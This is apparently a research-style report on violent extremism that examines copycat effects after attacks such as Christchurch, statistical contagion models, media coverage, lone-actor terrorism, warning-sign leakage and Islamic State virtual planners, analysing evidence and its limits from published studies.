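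Selection also makes a copy on an attacker's shelf weak evidence of the book's influence. An FBI specialist said in 1995 that agents found the book everywhere, and a writer for GNET with personal experience of the movement calls it a "figurative bible". Suppose 80 per cent of committed activists own it, and 85 per cent of those who turn violent do. Finding a copy would then multiply the probability that an activist turns violent by only 85/80, or about 1.06. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the share of violent activists who own the book means little without the share of all committed activists who do.

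After the Oklahoma City bombing, a New York publisher issued the novel for the general public, which allows a rough test. If the book could turn ordinary people into killers, this wider readership should have produced more of them. Berger's list has five entries from 1996 to 1999, after only two before that. But reporters had just learned to look for the book, and one of the five, a gang of bank robbers, had started in 1994. The next arrests or deaths of attackers on the list come in 2006. The movement was also shrinking after the bombing, so the test is weak. It cannot show whether the book won over new people or, as Berger thinks, mainly affected those who were already committed.

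A book may still change committed people who seek it out. To show that it changed an attacker's plan, an investigator would want messages or witnesses that establish what the plan was before and after he read it. Details borrowed from the book are most useful as evidence when the attacker had no other reason to adopt them, or when they hurt his chances. The Order's counterfeiting might be an example, since it brought the group little benefit and led to the arrests. An investigator could also compare the attacker with people in his circle who had the same grievances but had not read the book.

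What attackers say afterwards is weaker evidence, because a story can make a squalid crime sound like part of history. In 1998 three white men in Jasper, Texas, dragged a disabled black man to his death behind a truck. One of them told police, "We're starting The Turner Diaries early." Berger points out that the novel's story begins in 1991, seven years before the murder. Attackers in 2019 and 2023 used the phrase "the Day of the Rope", the novel's name for its mass lynchings, but by then people could pick up the phrase online without reading the book.

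McVeigh comes closest to passing these tests. He read the novel years before he had a plan, many people saw how attached he was to it, and his attack resembled Turner's. Nobody can say whether he would have attacked anyone after Waco if he had never read it, but it is more plausible that the novel influenced how he attacked.

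## Do attacks inspire further attacks?

Pierce had to invent an attacker for his readers to imitate, but since 2011 would-be white supremacist attackers have had real ones, with documents and videos to study. On 22 July that year, a Norwegian man bombed the government quarter in Oslo and then opened fire at a Labour Party youth camp, killing 77 people. In the hours before the attack, he sent a manifesto justifying it to thousands of far-right contacts. On 15 March 2019, an Australian who admired him killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He announced the attack and posted a manifesto on 8chan, an anonymous message board, and broadcast some of the killing live on Facebook. By the end of 2022, attackers in the United States, Norway, Germany, Sweden and Slovakia had named the Christchurch attacker as a model.

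| Attack | Killed | What the attacker took from earlier ones | What he changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | 51 | Ideas, a self-interview, sending a manifesto to officials and the press | Attacked Muslims; managed to stream |
| Poway, California, April 2019 | 1 | 8chan post, self-interview, attempted stream | Attacked a synagogue |
| El Paso, Texas, August 2019 | 23 | 8chan post, manifesto | Attacked Hispanic shoppers; no stream |
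| Bærum, Norway, August 2019 | 1 (his stepsister, at home) | Message-board post, attempted stream, choice of a mosque | Wrote no manifesto |
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 2 | Message-board post, self-interview, stream | Attacked a synagogue |
| Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | 10 | Whole pages of text, stream, names written on guns | Attacked Black shoppers |
| Bratislava, Slovakia, October 2022 | 2 | Online manifesto, praise of predecessors | Attacked people outside a gay bar; no stream |

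Contagion occurs when an attack, or publicity about it, makes further attacks more likely. The effect can appear within days or take years. In *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism*, Kupper, Christensen and colleagues (2022) use "contagion" only for a general rise in the chance of attacks that lasts a few weeks. They call it a copycat effect when someone imitates a particular attacker, perhaps months or years later. The attacks in the table are mostly evidence of slow effects, while most of the statistics concern fast ones.

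### What the attackers copied

Langman (2017), in *Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking*, points out that most researchers ask only whether one killer influenced another, although influence takes many forms. In these cases, shared ideas are the least useful evidence of who influenced whom. Nearly all of the attackers believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory in which a hidden elite deliberately replaces white populations with immigrants, but millions of people have come across that theory without reading any killer's manifesto.

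Shared wording is much better evidence of influence. Kupper and colleagues compared the manifestos, announcements, broadcasts and writing on weapons of ten attackers between 2011 and 2022. They cite an Anti-Defamation League analysis that found that 23 per cent of the Buffalo attacker's text matched the Christchurch manifesto word for word. He also interviewed himself, as the Christchurch attacker had. Of his 67 questions, 49 were identical to the earlier ones and most of the others differed by about a word. In places he replaced "muslims" with "blacks".

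Kupper and colleagues infer a chain of self-interviews, beginning in Norway, in which each served as a template for the next. The link from Norway to Christchurch is the weakest by their own counts. The Christchurch attacker copied none of the Norwegian's 73 questions directly, and only six of his own 87 were similar in content. School shooters in Finland in 2007 and Oregon in 2015 had also put questions to themselves. The Norwegian certainly influenced the Christchurch attacker, who named him and followed his methods, but the self-interview format could have come from several places.

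The attackers copied their predecessors' choice of target least. Those in Poway and Halle both first planned to attack Muslims, as the man they were imitating had, and then chose Jews. The Bratislava attacker wrote mainly about Jews but shot people outside a gay bar. These men seem to have taken from a predecessor a sense of permission and a way to publicise themselves, but each decided for himself who the enemy was.

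Some attackers also wanted to be counted among the earlier killers. Before he set out, the Bærum attacker posted a drawing that showed the Christchurch, Poway and El Paso gunmen as heroes. He wrote that the Christchurch gunman had "elected" him and that he was now electing whoever read the post. The Buffalo attacker wrote six predecessors' names on his guns. Kupper and colleagues think imitators try to surpass their models with new tactics or more deaths, but every attacker listed after Christchurch in the table killed fewer than half as many people as the Christchurch gunman, whom they admired.

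Sentences copied from a manifesto prove that an attacker read it, but not that he would have stayed at home without it. The Bærum case comes closest to showing that a manifesto made the difference, because the attacker reportedly watched the Christchurch video without acting and decided to attack only after reading the manifesto, eight days before his own attack. The Poway attacker, who struck six weeks after Christchurch, wrote that it had shown him it could be done. But Kupper and colleagues studied ten men with visible links to one another and had no comparison group, so their work cannot establish the share of far-right attacks that come from imitation, or the share of readers who go on to attack, which they leave to future research.

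### Estimating contagion from dates

Statisticians have tried to estimate the size of the effect from dates alone, using a model that seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a self-exciting model, the expected rate of attacks at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ (*n*/*T*) e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/*T*)

where the sum runs over every earlier attack, each at its own time *tᵢ*. The base rate μ covers attacks that would happen anyway. Each past attack adds a term that is largest immediately afterwards and then decays, with *T* as the average delay. The number *n* is how many further attacks one attack directly causes on average. If *n* is zero, only the base rate is left and no attack affects any other.

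*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) fitted a model of this kind to 232 American mass killings between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four dead. For the 176 that involved guns, it estimated *n* at 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.56, and *T* at about 13 days. The 13 days is an average, and the model places about a third of the triggered killings more than two weeks after the one that set them off, though people often quote the figure as if contagion stopped at that point.

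Triggered killings can trigger others. On average, one independent killing leads to 0.30 more, those lead to 0.09, those to 0.027, and so on. Counting the first killing, the total is 1/(1 − *n*), or 1/0.70, which is about 1.43. Ten killings that would have happened anyway therefore become about 14, and contagion accounts for 30 per cent of the total. The confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.14 to 2.27.

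For school shootings the estimate was 0.22. Towers and colleagues found no significant effect for shootings in which at most three people died, and suggested that these are too common to cause much of a sensation. They also found no sign that killings close together in time were close together geographically, as one would expect if people learned of them from national news.

Very few of the killings in this data are terrorism. The list includes any killing of four or more people by any means, and many of those are murders within a family. A man who kills his wife and children probably doesn't respond to the news in the same way as someone who has spent months reading manifestos. The 0.30 is best read as an estimate for American mass killings in general. There have been too few attacks like those in Christchurch and Buffalo to estimate a separate figure for them.

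### Could the clusters be chance?

Random events still bunch together. The Trace (2023) notes that a gunman killed nine people in Dayton, Ohio, a day after the El Paso attack, and that the Uvalde school shooting came less than two weeks after the Buffalo attack. None of these appeared to be directly linked. Towers and colleagues counted a mass killing with a gun every 12.5 days on average, so two in a fortnight was normal.

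In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018), Lankford and Tomek tested whether the same 232 killings clustered more than chance would predict. They compared the real clusters with those in 500 sets of random dates, and compared killings that had received more public attention with those that had received less. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they thought copying over longer periods might exist. In *Random Acts of Violence* (2017), King and Jacobson had similarly found that the timing of 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016 looked like that of independent events.

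Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that Lankford and Tomek had used a test with little chance of detecting contagion. One of their measures was the share of killings that fell within 14 days of the previous one. That share should be about 69 per cent without contagion and 71 per cent with contagion of the size that Towers and colleagues had estimated. The difference is small because contagion adds killings in the first few days but leaves fewer to come after about a week, and the two effects almost cancel by day 14. The observed figure was 71 per cent, but a sample of 232 is too small to distinguish this from 69 per cent.

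When Towers and colleagues compared the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted better. It also did better on 102 killings from 2014 to 2017 that neither side had used before. Towers and colleagues are right about the 14-day test, but the better fit is less conclusive. Their model allowed the base rate to change over the years while the rival model held it constant, so some of the advantage may have nothing to do with contagion. This objection does not apply to their 2015 paper, where the model without contagion had the same changing base rate.

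More flexible models have widened the range of estimates. In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2021) dropped the assumption that the effect decays along a fixed curve and fitted their model to four lists of American mass shootings. Each shooting led to an estimated 0.46 to 0.90 others, depending on the list. By the same calculation as before, each independent shooting would result in a total of about two shootings at the low estimate and ten at the high one, including itself. The estimated share of triggered shootings that came within two weeks ranged from 2 per cent to 90 per cent.

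These numbers differ so much that they probably don't all measure the same thing. Boyd and Molyneux assumed a constant base rate, as they acknowledge. If shootings become more common for an unrelated reason, the increase will be counted as contagion, because nothing else in such a model can account for it. In one of their lists, 40 per cent of the shootings came in the last five of 21 years.

The newest attempt, *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026), separated 200 public shootings since 1966 by whether the gunman died at the scene. It estimates that a shooting whose perpetrator survived led on average to 0.34 later ones in which the gunman died (interval 0.09 to 0.81), with a typical delay of 20 days. The delay falls to about four days when only the years since 2000 are included. Diouane and Silver suggest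 this is because arrests and trials keep a survivor in the news. They also report that *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* (Hornberger, King and Jacobson, 2025) found no prominent effect, though possibly a subtle one.

Together, these studies make a large short-term effect across all American mass killings unlikely. A small effect is plausible, but researchers may never be able to confirm or rule it out from the dates of the killings alone.

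### Does the news cause it?

A better approach is to find something that changes the amount of coverage without otherwise affecting potential attackers. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, used deadly disasters around the world, such as earthquakes and floods, which leave evening news programmes less time for shootings. They studied ABC's main evening programme from January 2013 to June 2016 and found that more coverage of shootings led to more mass shootings over the next four to ten days. The number of murders in general did not change with coverage.

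Jetter, *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, applies the same approach to 61,132 days with attacks in 201 countries. More coverage in the New York Times encouraged further attacks in the same country. Organisations that can adjust their plans to publicity carried out many of those attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about self-starters.

By contrast, the criminologist James Alan Fox and colleagues found no short-term effect of news coverage on public mass shootings, according to Diouane and Silver's review. The teams may disagree partly because they counted different things, since Boyd and Molyneux's results depended heavily on which list they used. Jetter and Walker's design is better for identifying causes, but they assume that distant disasters affect shootings only through the news, and their data cover three and a half years of one television programme.

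### Imitation that takes years

Jetter and Walker also found that mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest ones. The Buffalo attacker originally planned to attack on the anniversary of the Christchurch attack. A model limited to effects within two weeks of a killing would not detect that kind of influence.

The dates in the table show how much it would miss. Poway came 43 days after Christchurch, El Paso 141 days and Buffalo more than three years. If contagion decayed as Towers and colleagues estimated, only about 4 per cent of triggered attacks would come as late as Poway did, and about one in 40,000 as late as El Paso. Yet both attackers named Christchurch as their inspiration. Only the one-week gap between El Paso and Bærum fits the model.

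A model with a constant base rate can count a long-term trend as contagion. Letting the base rate change over time helps prevent this, but if imitators spread their attacks over several years, those attacks raise the base rate, and the model counts them as killings that would have happened anyway. The dates of attacks alone can't separate slow imitation from a shared cause that also builds slowly, such as a political grievance or easier access to guns.

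Researchers studying slow imitation therefore have to start from evidence about individuals. Adam Lankford, who had found no short-term contagion, did this with Jason Silva. PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters* reports that they identified 205 attackers whose writings, posts or police files showed a clear link to an earlier attacker. Nearly 80 per cent attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. The Norway and Christchurch attacks, seven years and eight months apart, are close to that average. Copycats and their role models were nearly three times as likely as randomly matched attackers to choose the same type of place.

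The imitators also killed ten fewer people on average than their role models. Lankford and Silva suggest that attacks may become less deadly with each imitation. Selection could produce the same result, because attackers become famous by killing unusually many people, and most of their imitators will kill fewer.

Preparation probably explains part of the delay. Diouane and Silver point out that a public mass shooting takes extensive planning, including choosing a target and acquiring weapons, so it often takes a long time for someone who has been inspired to be able to act. Someone who begins to plan on the day he sees another attack on the news may well act after the period that the short-term models cover. Countries where such attacks are more frequent can also develop their own role models, according to de Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025).

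### Terrorgram

The attackers of 2019 mostly learned about their predecessors on their own. The Terrorgram Collective, a network of neo-Nazi channels on the messaging service Telegram, deliberately tried to produce imitators. It called successful killers "saints", and in one video it celebrated more than a hundred attacks and promised future attackers the same honour. The Bratislava gunman thanked the group in his manifesto, and it declared him its first saint.

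In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two of its leaders, a woman in California and a man in Idaho, with 15 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of Transnational Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes*. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the pair allegedly worked together on the group's videos and publications. In December 2025 a judge sentenced the woman to 30 years for soliciting hate crimes, soliciting the murder of federal officials and conspiring to support terrorists. Hoodline's *Elk Grove Terror Boss Dallas Humber Jailed for 30 Years* (2025), which follows the government's account, links her instructions to attacks in Slovakia, Brazil and Turkey and to several foiled plots in the United States.

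An FBI official said in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement that the group had "inspired and guided" people to commit violence. The two verbs describe different points on the scale from inspired to directed. Someone who watched a video and acted was inspired, while someone who took advice from the channel's leaders was closer to enabled. Prosecutors had an easier task here than in Ullah's case because they charged the people making the appeals and did not have to prove that a stranger who answered an appeal was under the group's control.

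### Attackers without a clear cause

Several recent attackers copied earlier killers without sharing their cause. In 2021 a 15-year-old in Eslöv, Sweden, stabbed a teacher at his school after covering his bedroom with Nazi symbols and a quotation from the Halle attacker's broadcast. Kupper and colleagues note that he was not white. In December 2024 a 15-year-old girl killed two people at her school in Madison, Wisconsin, apparently inspired by male mass shooters. Five weeks later a Black teenager who had praised both her and white supremacists killed a fellow student in Nashville. The person who shot children at a Catholic church in Minneapolis in August 2025 had covered the weapons with contradictory slogans and the names of earlier killers.

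Such attackers may be drawn mainly by the chance to join the list of killers. They are hard to fit into Beam's scheme, in which volunteers act alike because they share beliefs. These attackers imitate the same killers but can believe almost anything.

American authorities use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for people who commit crimes out of a general hatred of society. The best-known network of this kind is 764, which a Texas teenager started around 2021. Its members befriend children online, then blackmail them into producing sexual images, hurting themselves or torturing animals. They share the recordings to gain standing in the group. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in 2025 about similar communities, which recruit children as both victims and offenders and rank members by how much material they contribute. American prosecutors say that Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi group,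 similarly asked would-be members to film themselves assaulting someone.

In August 2026 a judge sentenced a 27-year-old Tennessee man to 77 years in prison for targeting young girls as part of the online extremist network 764. CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026) describes the sentence as a record, and ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026) reports that he was known as the network's most prolific member. Most of the network's crimes involve abusing children rather than attacking the public. The network is relevant here because it rewards members for violence without requiring them to believe in anything, so a recruit has no doctrine to doubt or political outcome to be disappointed by.

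### Does it help to withhold names or remove videos?

Campaigns such as No Notoriety ask journalists to report attacks without making the attacker famous. Silva told PsyPost that his and Lankford's findings directly support this, because copycats seem to depend almost entirely on the news and social media for what they know about the attackers they imitate. This is a good reason to expect that withholding names would help, but Silva and Lankford did not test whether it does. Jetter and Walker's results support reducing coverage overall, but don't show whether names matter more than the amount of airtime.

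The best evidence that changes in reporting can save lives comes from coverage of suicide. In 1987 Austrian newspapers agreed to stop sensational reports of suicides on the Vienna underground, and the number of suicides there fell sharply within months. Such changes may do less to prevent mass killings, because many people who consider suicide are in a crisis that may pass, whereas a mass killer who has prepared for a long time has probably already learned about his predecessors.

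The Christchurch attack suggests that withholding an attacker's name is not enough to prevent imitation. New Zealand's prime minister refused to say the attacker's name, and the country's censor banned both his video and his manifesto. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. The attacker still became the most imitated far-right attacker of his generation, because the people who wanted to copy him did not rely on official statements for their information.

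Closing a website has had similarly limited results. 8chan went offline after the El Paso attack, the third that year to be announced there by its perpetrator. A week later the Bærum attacker posted on a similar board called Endchan, and the Halle attacker later used another, Meguca. Kupper and colleagues think much the same people read all these boards. In May 2022 the streaming site Twitch cut off the Buffalo attacker's broadcast within two minutes, but a viewer had saved a copy, and millions watched it elsewhere.

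These cases show that determined imitators can get around removal, but not that removal is useless, because nobody can observe the people who would have seen a video if it had stayed up. Most people who come across such material are not looking for it, and removal probably works best on them. If a few of them would otherwise have become interested enough to look for more, taking the video down could prevent attacks several years later, and a study of the following two weeks would not detect that effect.

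## How alone are lone attackers?

The men who copied the Christchurch attack each struck alone, but they read much the same message boards, and several announced their attacks there beforehand. Journalists often call such attackers "lone wolves", a term that came from American right-wing extremists such as Alex Curtis. The term implies that a person not only attacked alone but also radicalised and prepared alone. Most of the lone actors researchers have studied attacked alone, and most prepared without help, but only a minority came to their beliefs without any known contact with other extremists.

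### Contacts, helpers and orders

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) lists 119 people who had carried out or planned attacks as lone actors, and much of the later research starts from this list. Many of them were socially isolated, but they also regularly took part in activities with a wider movement, pressure group or terrorist organisation. About half had dealt with members of radical networks face to face, and 35 per cent had done so online. Some of this contact is explained by the study's definition of a lone actor, which included past and present members of extremist groups who attacked on their own initiative.

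Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, looked more closely at 55 attackers and would-be attackers in Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. They took the 43 best-documented cases from the earlier list and added 12 more, eight of them Dutch. One researcher coded every case on 198 variables, mostly from press reports, biographies and court documents. He had police files for only five cases. Of the 55, 62 per cent had been in contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 29 per cent, about 16 people, had no known contacts of this kind. Information on contacts was missing for the other 9 per cent. Thirty-one per cent of the 55 had at some point been recognised members of, or participants in, a radical, extremist or terrorist group.

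Help with the attack was much less common. Others helped plan it in 16 per cent of cases and helped prepare it in 29 per cent, for example by giving technical advice or offering a place to hide afterwards. Someone pressed or guided the attacker to act in only two cases, and only one attacker received an order. Most of these cases predate 2011, so the figures are weak evidence about the volunteers whom the Islamic State later coached by message.

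The FBI's study, which the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* summarises, covers 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the researchers used the bureau's case files, police reports, academic work and press coverage. Attackers had to have radicalised mostly in the United States, and to have both carried out the attack and been its main planner. Because this rule excluded anyone following somebody else's plan, the study is a poor guide to how often lone attackers have outside help, but it is more useful on what the people around them noticed.

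Hofmann (2020), in *How “Alone” are Lone-Actors?*, distinguished between ties that other studies tend to lump together. He mapped who shared each of two attackers' ideology, who received signals of his intentions and who supported him in the 24 months before his first attack. A related report, also called *How “Alone” are Lone-Actors?*, covers McVeigh and the man who shot a soldier dead at Canada's national war memorial in 2014. It found that both belonged to larger ideological and operational networks. As the report acknowledges, two cases cannot show how common this is. McVeigh is also an odd choice for a study of lone attackers, since a jury convicted Nichols of conspiring with him.

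### Should researchers drop the category?

In *End of the Lone Wolf* (2017), Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues argue that social ties matter at every stage, from adopting extremist beliefs to preparing an attack, and that most lone actors are careless and talkative. They attribute the popular image of lone attackers to exceptional cases, chiefly the Norwegian attacker of 2011 and the Unabomber, who killed three people over 17 years. They call truly lone attackers "anomalies" and would place all attackers on a continuum from truly lone to group-based.

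Newer data support the idea of a continuum between lone actors and group members. The American research organisation CNA (2025) scored 319 people who committed domestic terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020 on how closely they were affiliated with groups. The scores did not bunch at the top and bottom of the scale, as we would expect if lone actors and group members were two distinct kinds of people.

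The word "anomalies" is too strong, however. By the team's own figures, more than a quarter of the 55 had no known extremist contacts. *End of the Lone Wolf* also cites a finding that 78 per cent had outside encouragement or justification for violence, but that figure includes propaganda and "role models" whom the attacker knew only through the media. Most of us would still say that a man who reads manifestos in his bedroom is alone, even though other people have influenced him. The article's first example of a lone actor who had help is McVeigh, but under its own definition, two people who plan an attack together are not lone actors.

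Mullins had defended the category a few months earlier, when commentators were calling the lone wolf a myth. He pointed out that Dutch researchers had acknowledged a decade before that lone actors often sympathise with extremist movements and may once have belonged to them. He wrote that most analysts define lone actors by the fact that nobody else commands or controls their attacks. A person with many extremist friends can still be a lone actor under that definition, although it is often hard to tell whether contact amounts to control.

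He gave three practical reasons to keep the term. Lone actors are less visible, because they stand outside known networks or at their edges. They are less predictable, so agencies that do notice them often lack grounds to intervene. They are also less capable, because nobody has trained them. A study of 476 American terrorist incidents, cited by Schuurman and colleagues, gives some support to the point about visibility. Groups and cells carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors did, so the police have fewer chances to notice a lone actor. CNA (2025) likewise noted in December that, according to the literature, lone attackers are harder to catch.

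The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Mullins also puts attackers on a spectrum, and both sides think most lone actors are amateurs. The label "lone" is useful for describing how someone carried out an attack, but misleading as a description of his life before it.

### What company provides, and why some people lack it

Other extremists can pass on their beliefs and make violence seem acceptable. A third of the 55 had socialised with leaders or authority figures in extremist groups. Schuurman and colleagues argue that hearing such people call violence right and effective helps someone overcome the ordinary reluctance to hurt others. The Fort Hood gunman sought this kind of approval when he wrote to al-Awlaki. Other extremists can also teach skills, though the figures on help with preparation suggest they do so less often.

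Other people can also restrain a potential attacker. When choosing a target, some of the 55 considered whether friends or family might be caught up in the attack. A group may also reject a member's plan as foolish or decide that the time is wrong. Researchers know much less about restraint than about encouragement, because people whose friends talked them out of an attack rarely appear in databases of attackers.

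Many lone actors did not choose to be alone. *End of the Lone Wolf* describes a Polish man, arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, who apparently went ahead alone after failing to recruit a cell. The neo-Nazi who bombed London in 1999, killing three people, may also have tried to form a cell first. Others left groups or lost them. Members of the same research team traced the relationships of 30 lone actors over time and found that about half had been established members of a radical scene. The rest had stayed at its edges, some because they hesitated to commit and some because others found them too difficult or unstable.

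Schuurman and Carthy, in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, compared lone actors with people who joined terrorist groups. The lone actors had spent less time in settings that lead people into group violence, and their limited social skills seem to have played a part. Beam imagined his phantom cells as capable activists who would avoid organisations for tactical reasons, but many real lone actors would have liked to join an organisation and could not find one that would accept them.

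### Mental illness

Researchers find mental illness more often among lone actors than among members of terrorist groups. In the best-known comparison, Emily Corner and Paul Gill matched 119 lone actors with a sample of group-based terrorists in 2015. Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, report the main result, that a lone actor was 13.49 times as likely to have a mental illness. This figure is a ratio of odds, so it exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of rates. If 3 in every 100 group members had a mental illness, about 29 in every 100 lone actors would, which is roughly ten times as many.

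Corner and Gill stressed that the difference does not show that illness caused the violence. Groups may turn away recruits who seem unstable, which would lower the rate among their members and leave the people they rejected to act alone. Illness can also make friendships hard to keep. Lawyers and reporters probably look harder for a diagnosis when an attacker had no comrades whose influence might explain the attack. In CNA's data, too, people with weaker group ties were more likely to have a history of mental health problems, even though the researchers also counted people without a formal diagnosis.

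A diagnosis of mental illness is nearly useless for spotting attackers in advance, because almost nobody who has one commits terrorism. It also does not mean that an attacker acted on impulse. Of the 55, 71 per cent had at least a rudimentary plan, and most weighed practical constraints when choosing a target.

### Does online company replace the other kind?

Some lone attackers evidently find a network online. The European Commission (2021) examined the posts of the Christchurch attacker and the four men who copied him in the following months, and found that all five were embedded in white supremacist communities online. *Terrorism and the internet* reports that more than 80 per cent of 231 Islamic State terrorists in the United States between 2010 and 2020 had interacted online with people who shared their views. It also cites a British study in which lone actors were 2.64 times as likely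 as group members to learn online. Counter-IED Report's *Lone Actor Terrorism* suggests that the internet can act as a substitute network for people who lack one in person.

Online contacts are probably better at supplying belief and approval than restraint. A stranger on a message board can praise an attack, but he can't see that a man has stopped going to work or is keeping weapons at home. Most people also have both online and offline contacts. Gill, in *Lone-actor terrorism*, calls "online radicalisation" a misnomer, and a comparison of 439 people suggests that offline contacts still produce the more dangerous attackers.

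Some recent attackers seem to have had little company of either kind. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* says the man who killed 14 people with a vehicle in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 radicalised in isolation, which gave the authorities fewer chances to discover his plans. CNA found that offenders with no clear ideology were less integrated into extremist communities than others and less likely to tell people what they intended. If such attackers are becoming more common, the older studies overstate how sociable lone actors now are. But CNA's data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether this is happening.

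### Why people miss the warnings

Leakage is an attacker's disclosure of his intent to other people before he acts. Many studies also count disclosures of extremist beliefs, which is one reason their figures differ so much.

| Study | What other people learned | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Schuurman and colleagues, 55 people | His extremist beliefs | 86% |
| | That he was doing something suspicious and possibly violent | 58% |
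| | A specific intention, such as killing a particular person | 26% |
| Gill and colleagues, 119 people | His extremist ideology | 79% |
| | His intent to commit terrorism (known to family or friends) | 64% |
| | Details of his preparations | 58% |
| RUSI, lone actors in Europe | Extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
| FBI, 52 attacks | His planning or preparation | 25% |

The Gill figures come from Rose and Morrison, and the FBI's from HSToday. The low figure from RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, is surprising because its definition was broad. This may be partly because Schuurman and colleagues chose well-documented cases, in which a friend's recollection is more likely to have survived. Schuurman and colleagues also relied heavily on the press. However, *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used restricted data on British cases and also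 found that the vast majority of lone actors had shown signs of a grievance, growing intent and planning.

The FBI looked only at people who had carried out attacks, while the samples of Gill and Schuurman also included people the police had stopped. This could produce a large difference in leakage rates even if plotters everywhere talk equally often. Suppose that 80 of 100 plotters tell somebody, and that the police stop half of those 80 as a result. That leaves 40 attackers who talked and 20 who did not, so a study of completed attacks would put leakage at 67 per cent instead of 80. A lower rate among successful attackers can therefore mean that reports are helping the police to stop attacks.

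The FBI study also found that people worried about the attackers far more often than they knew of their plans. All 52 attackers had behaved in ways that worried people around them, and 96 per cent had produced a letter, video or other statement for others to see, according to Neavling's *FBI Study on ‘Lone Offender Terrorism’ Reveals Common Traits Among Attackers*. But somebody knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of cases. A worried relative may be able to report only that a man is angry and has changed.

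The people who hear the most about an attacker's plans may also be the least likely to call the police. Rose and Morrison studied the court records of 31 Americans convicted over plots or other support for violence inspired by the Islamic State. They tended to express general support in writing, online and to the public, but more often described their intentions and plans in conversation with people they took for fellow sympathisers. Some of those people were undercover FBI agents, so the pattern partly reflects how the bureau builds its cases. RUSI found that the audience also varied with ideology. Friends or family received 45 per cent of the leakage from religiously inspired attackers but only 18 per cent of that from right-wing ones.

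Even people willing to report will mostly report someone harmless. If one adult in ten knew someone with extremist views, a country with 50 million adults would have 5 million people with something to report. *End of the Lone Wolf* counts 125 lone-actor cases in all of Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, or about three a year. Schuurman and colleagues therefore suggest looking for signs of capability as well as intent, since far more people make threats than acquire the means to carry them out.

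Timing makes this harder because, on average, the 55 began to reveal their beliefs and intentions years before they attacked, and most of their preparations came later. An official who follows up an early remark may find no weapon or plan because neither exists yet, and will then have good reason to close the case. About half of the 55 had some contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over unrelated matters, and 27 per cent were already under suspicion of terrorism. In CNA's American data, 61.5 per cent had been in contact with police, mental health workers, teachers or similar professionals before they attacked.

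The young man who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred three times to government prevention programmes, as *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* notes. A government review later found that officials had closed his case too soon and had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) recommends standing threat assessment teams, which can put together what different people have noticed and manage a case over time. The study found that the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had shown 72 per cent of the warning signs on a standard checklist. But it assessed him after the attack, and a team would have to distinguish him beforehand from people who show many of the same signs and never attack anyone.

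## What does a virtual planner add?

From about 2014, the Islamic State's virtual planners, whom some researchers call virtual entrepreneurs or cybercoaches, began advising some distant sympathisers by message. This gave the sympathisers personal attention that a video could not provide. According to HSToday, Hegghammer and Nesser were apparently the first to treat the resulting plots as a distinct type, which they called "remote communication with directives" in 2015.

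Al-Awlaki had already coached a British Airways employee by email, but the Islamic State had encrypted apps, its own territory and enough staff to do this systematically. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, describes a division for foreign operations with teams organised by region and language. Al-Adnani is thought to have led it, mostly by approving operations. If so, he oversaw the group's private coaching as well as making its best-known broadcast call for attacks. It is unclear how closely individual planners followed orders from above.

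### From first message to recorded pledge

Contact usually began in public, on Twitter or through Islamic State's publications, and then moved to private messages. In late 2015, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, found contact details for a planner called Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani in one of the group's online documents.

The planner then had to find out whether the stranger was serious. The staff of a training camp can watch a recruit for weeks, but al-Sudani had only the man's messages to go on, so he used the attack as a test. The Rochester man wanted to join the group in Libya, but al-Sudani told him to carry out an attack at home first and promised to vouch for him afterwards.

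This also turned a would-be emigrant into an attacker, which was one of the main ways planners helped the group. Junaid Hussain, the hacker who published lists of American targets, did the same with an Ohio man after the two agreed that going to an airport had become too dangerous. In Europe, people who could not get to a war zone were behind at least 25 plots between January 2014 and June 2019. In 13 of these, a plotter was in contact with the Islamic State, and the contact was nearly always only electronic.

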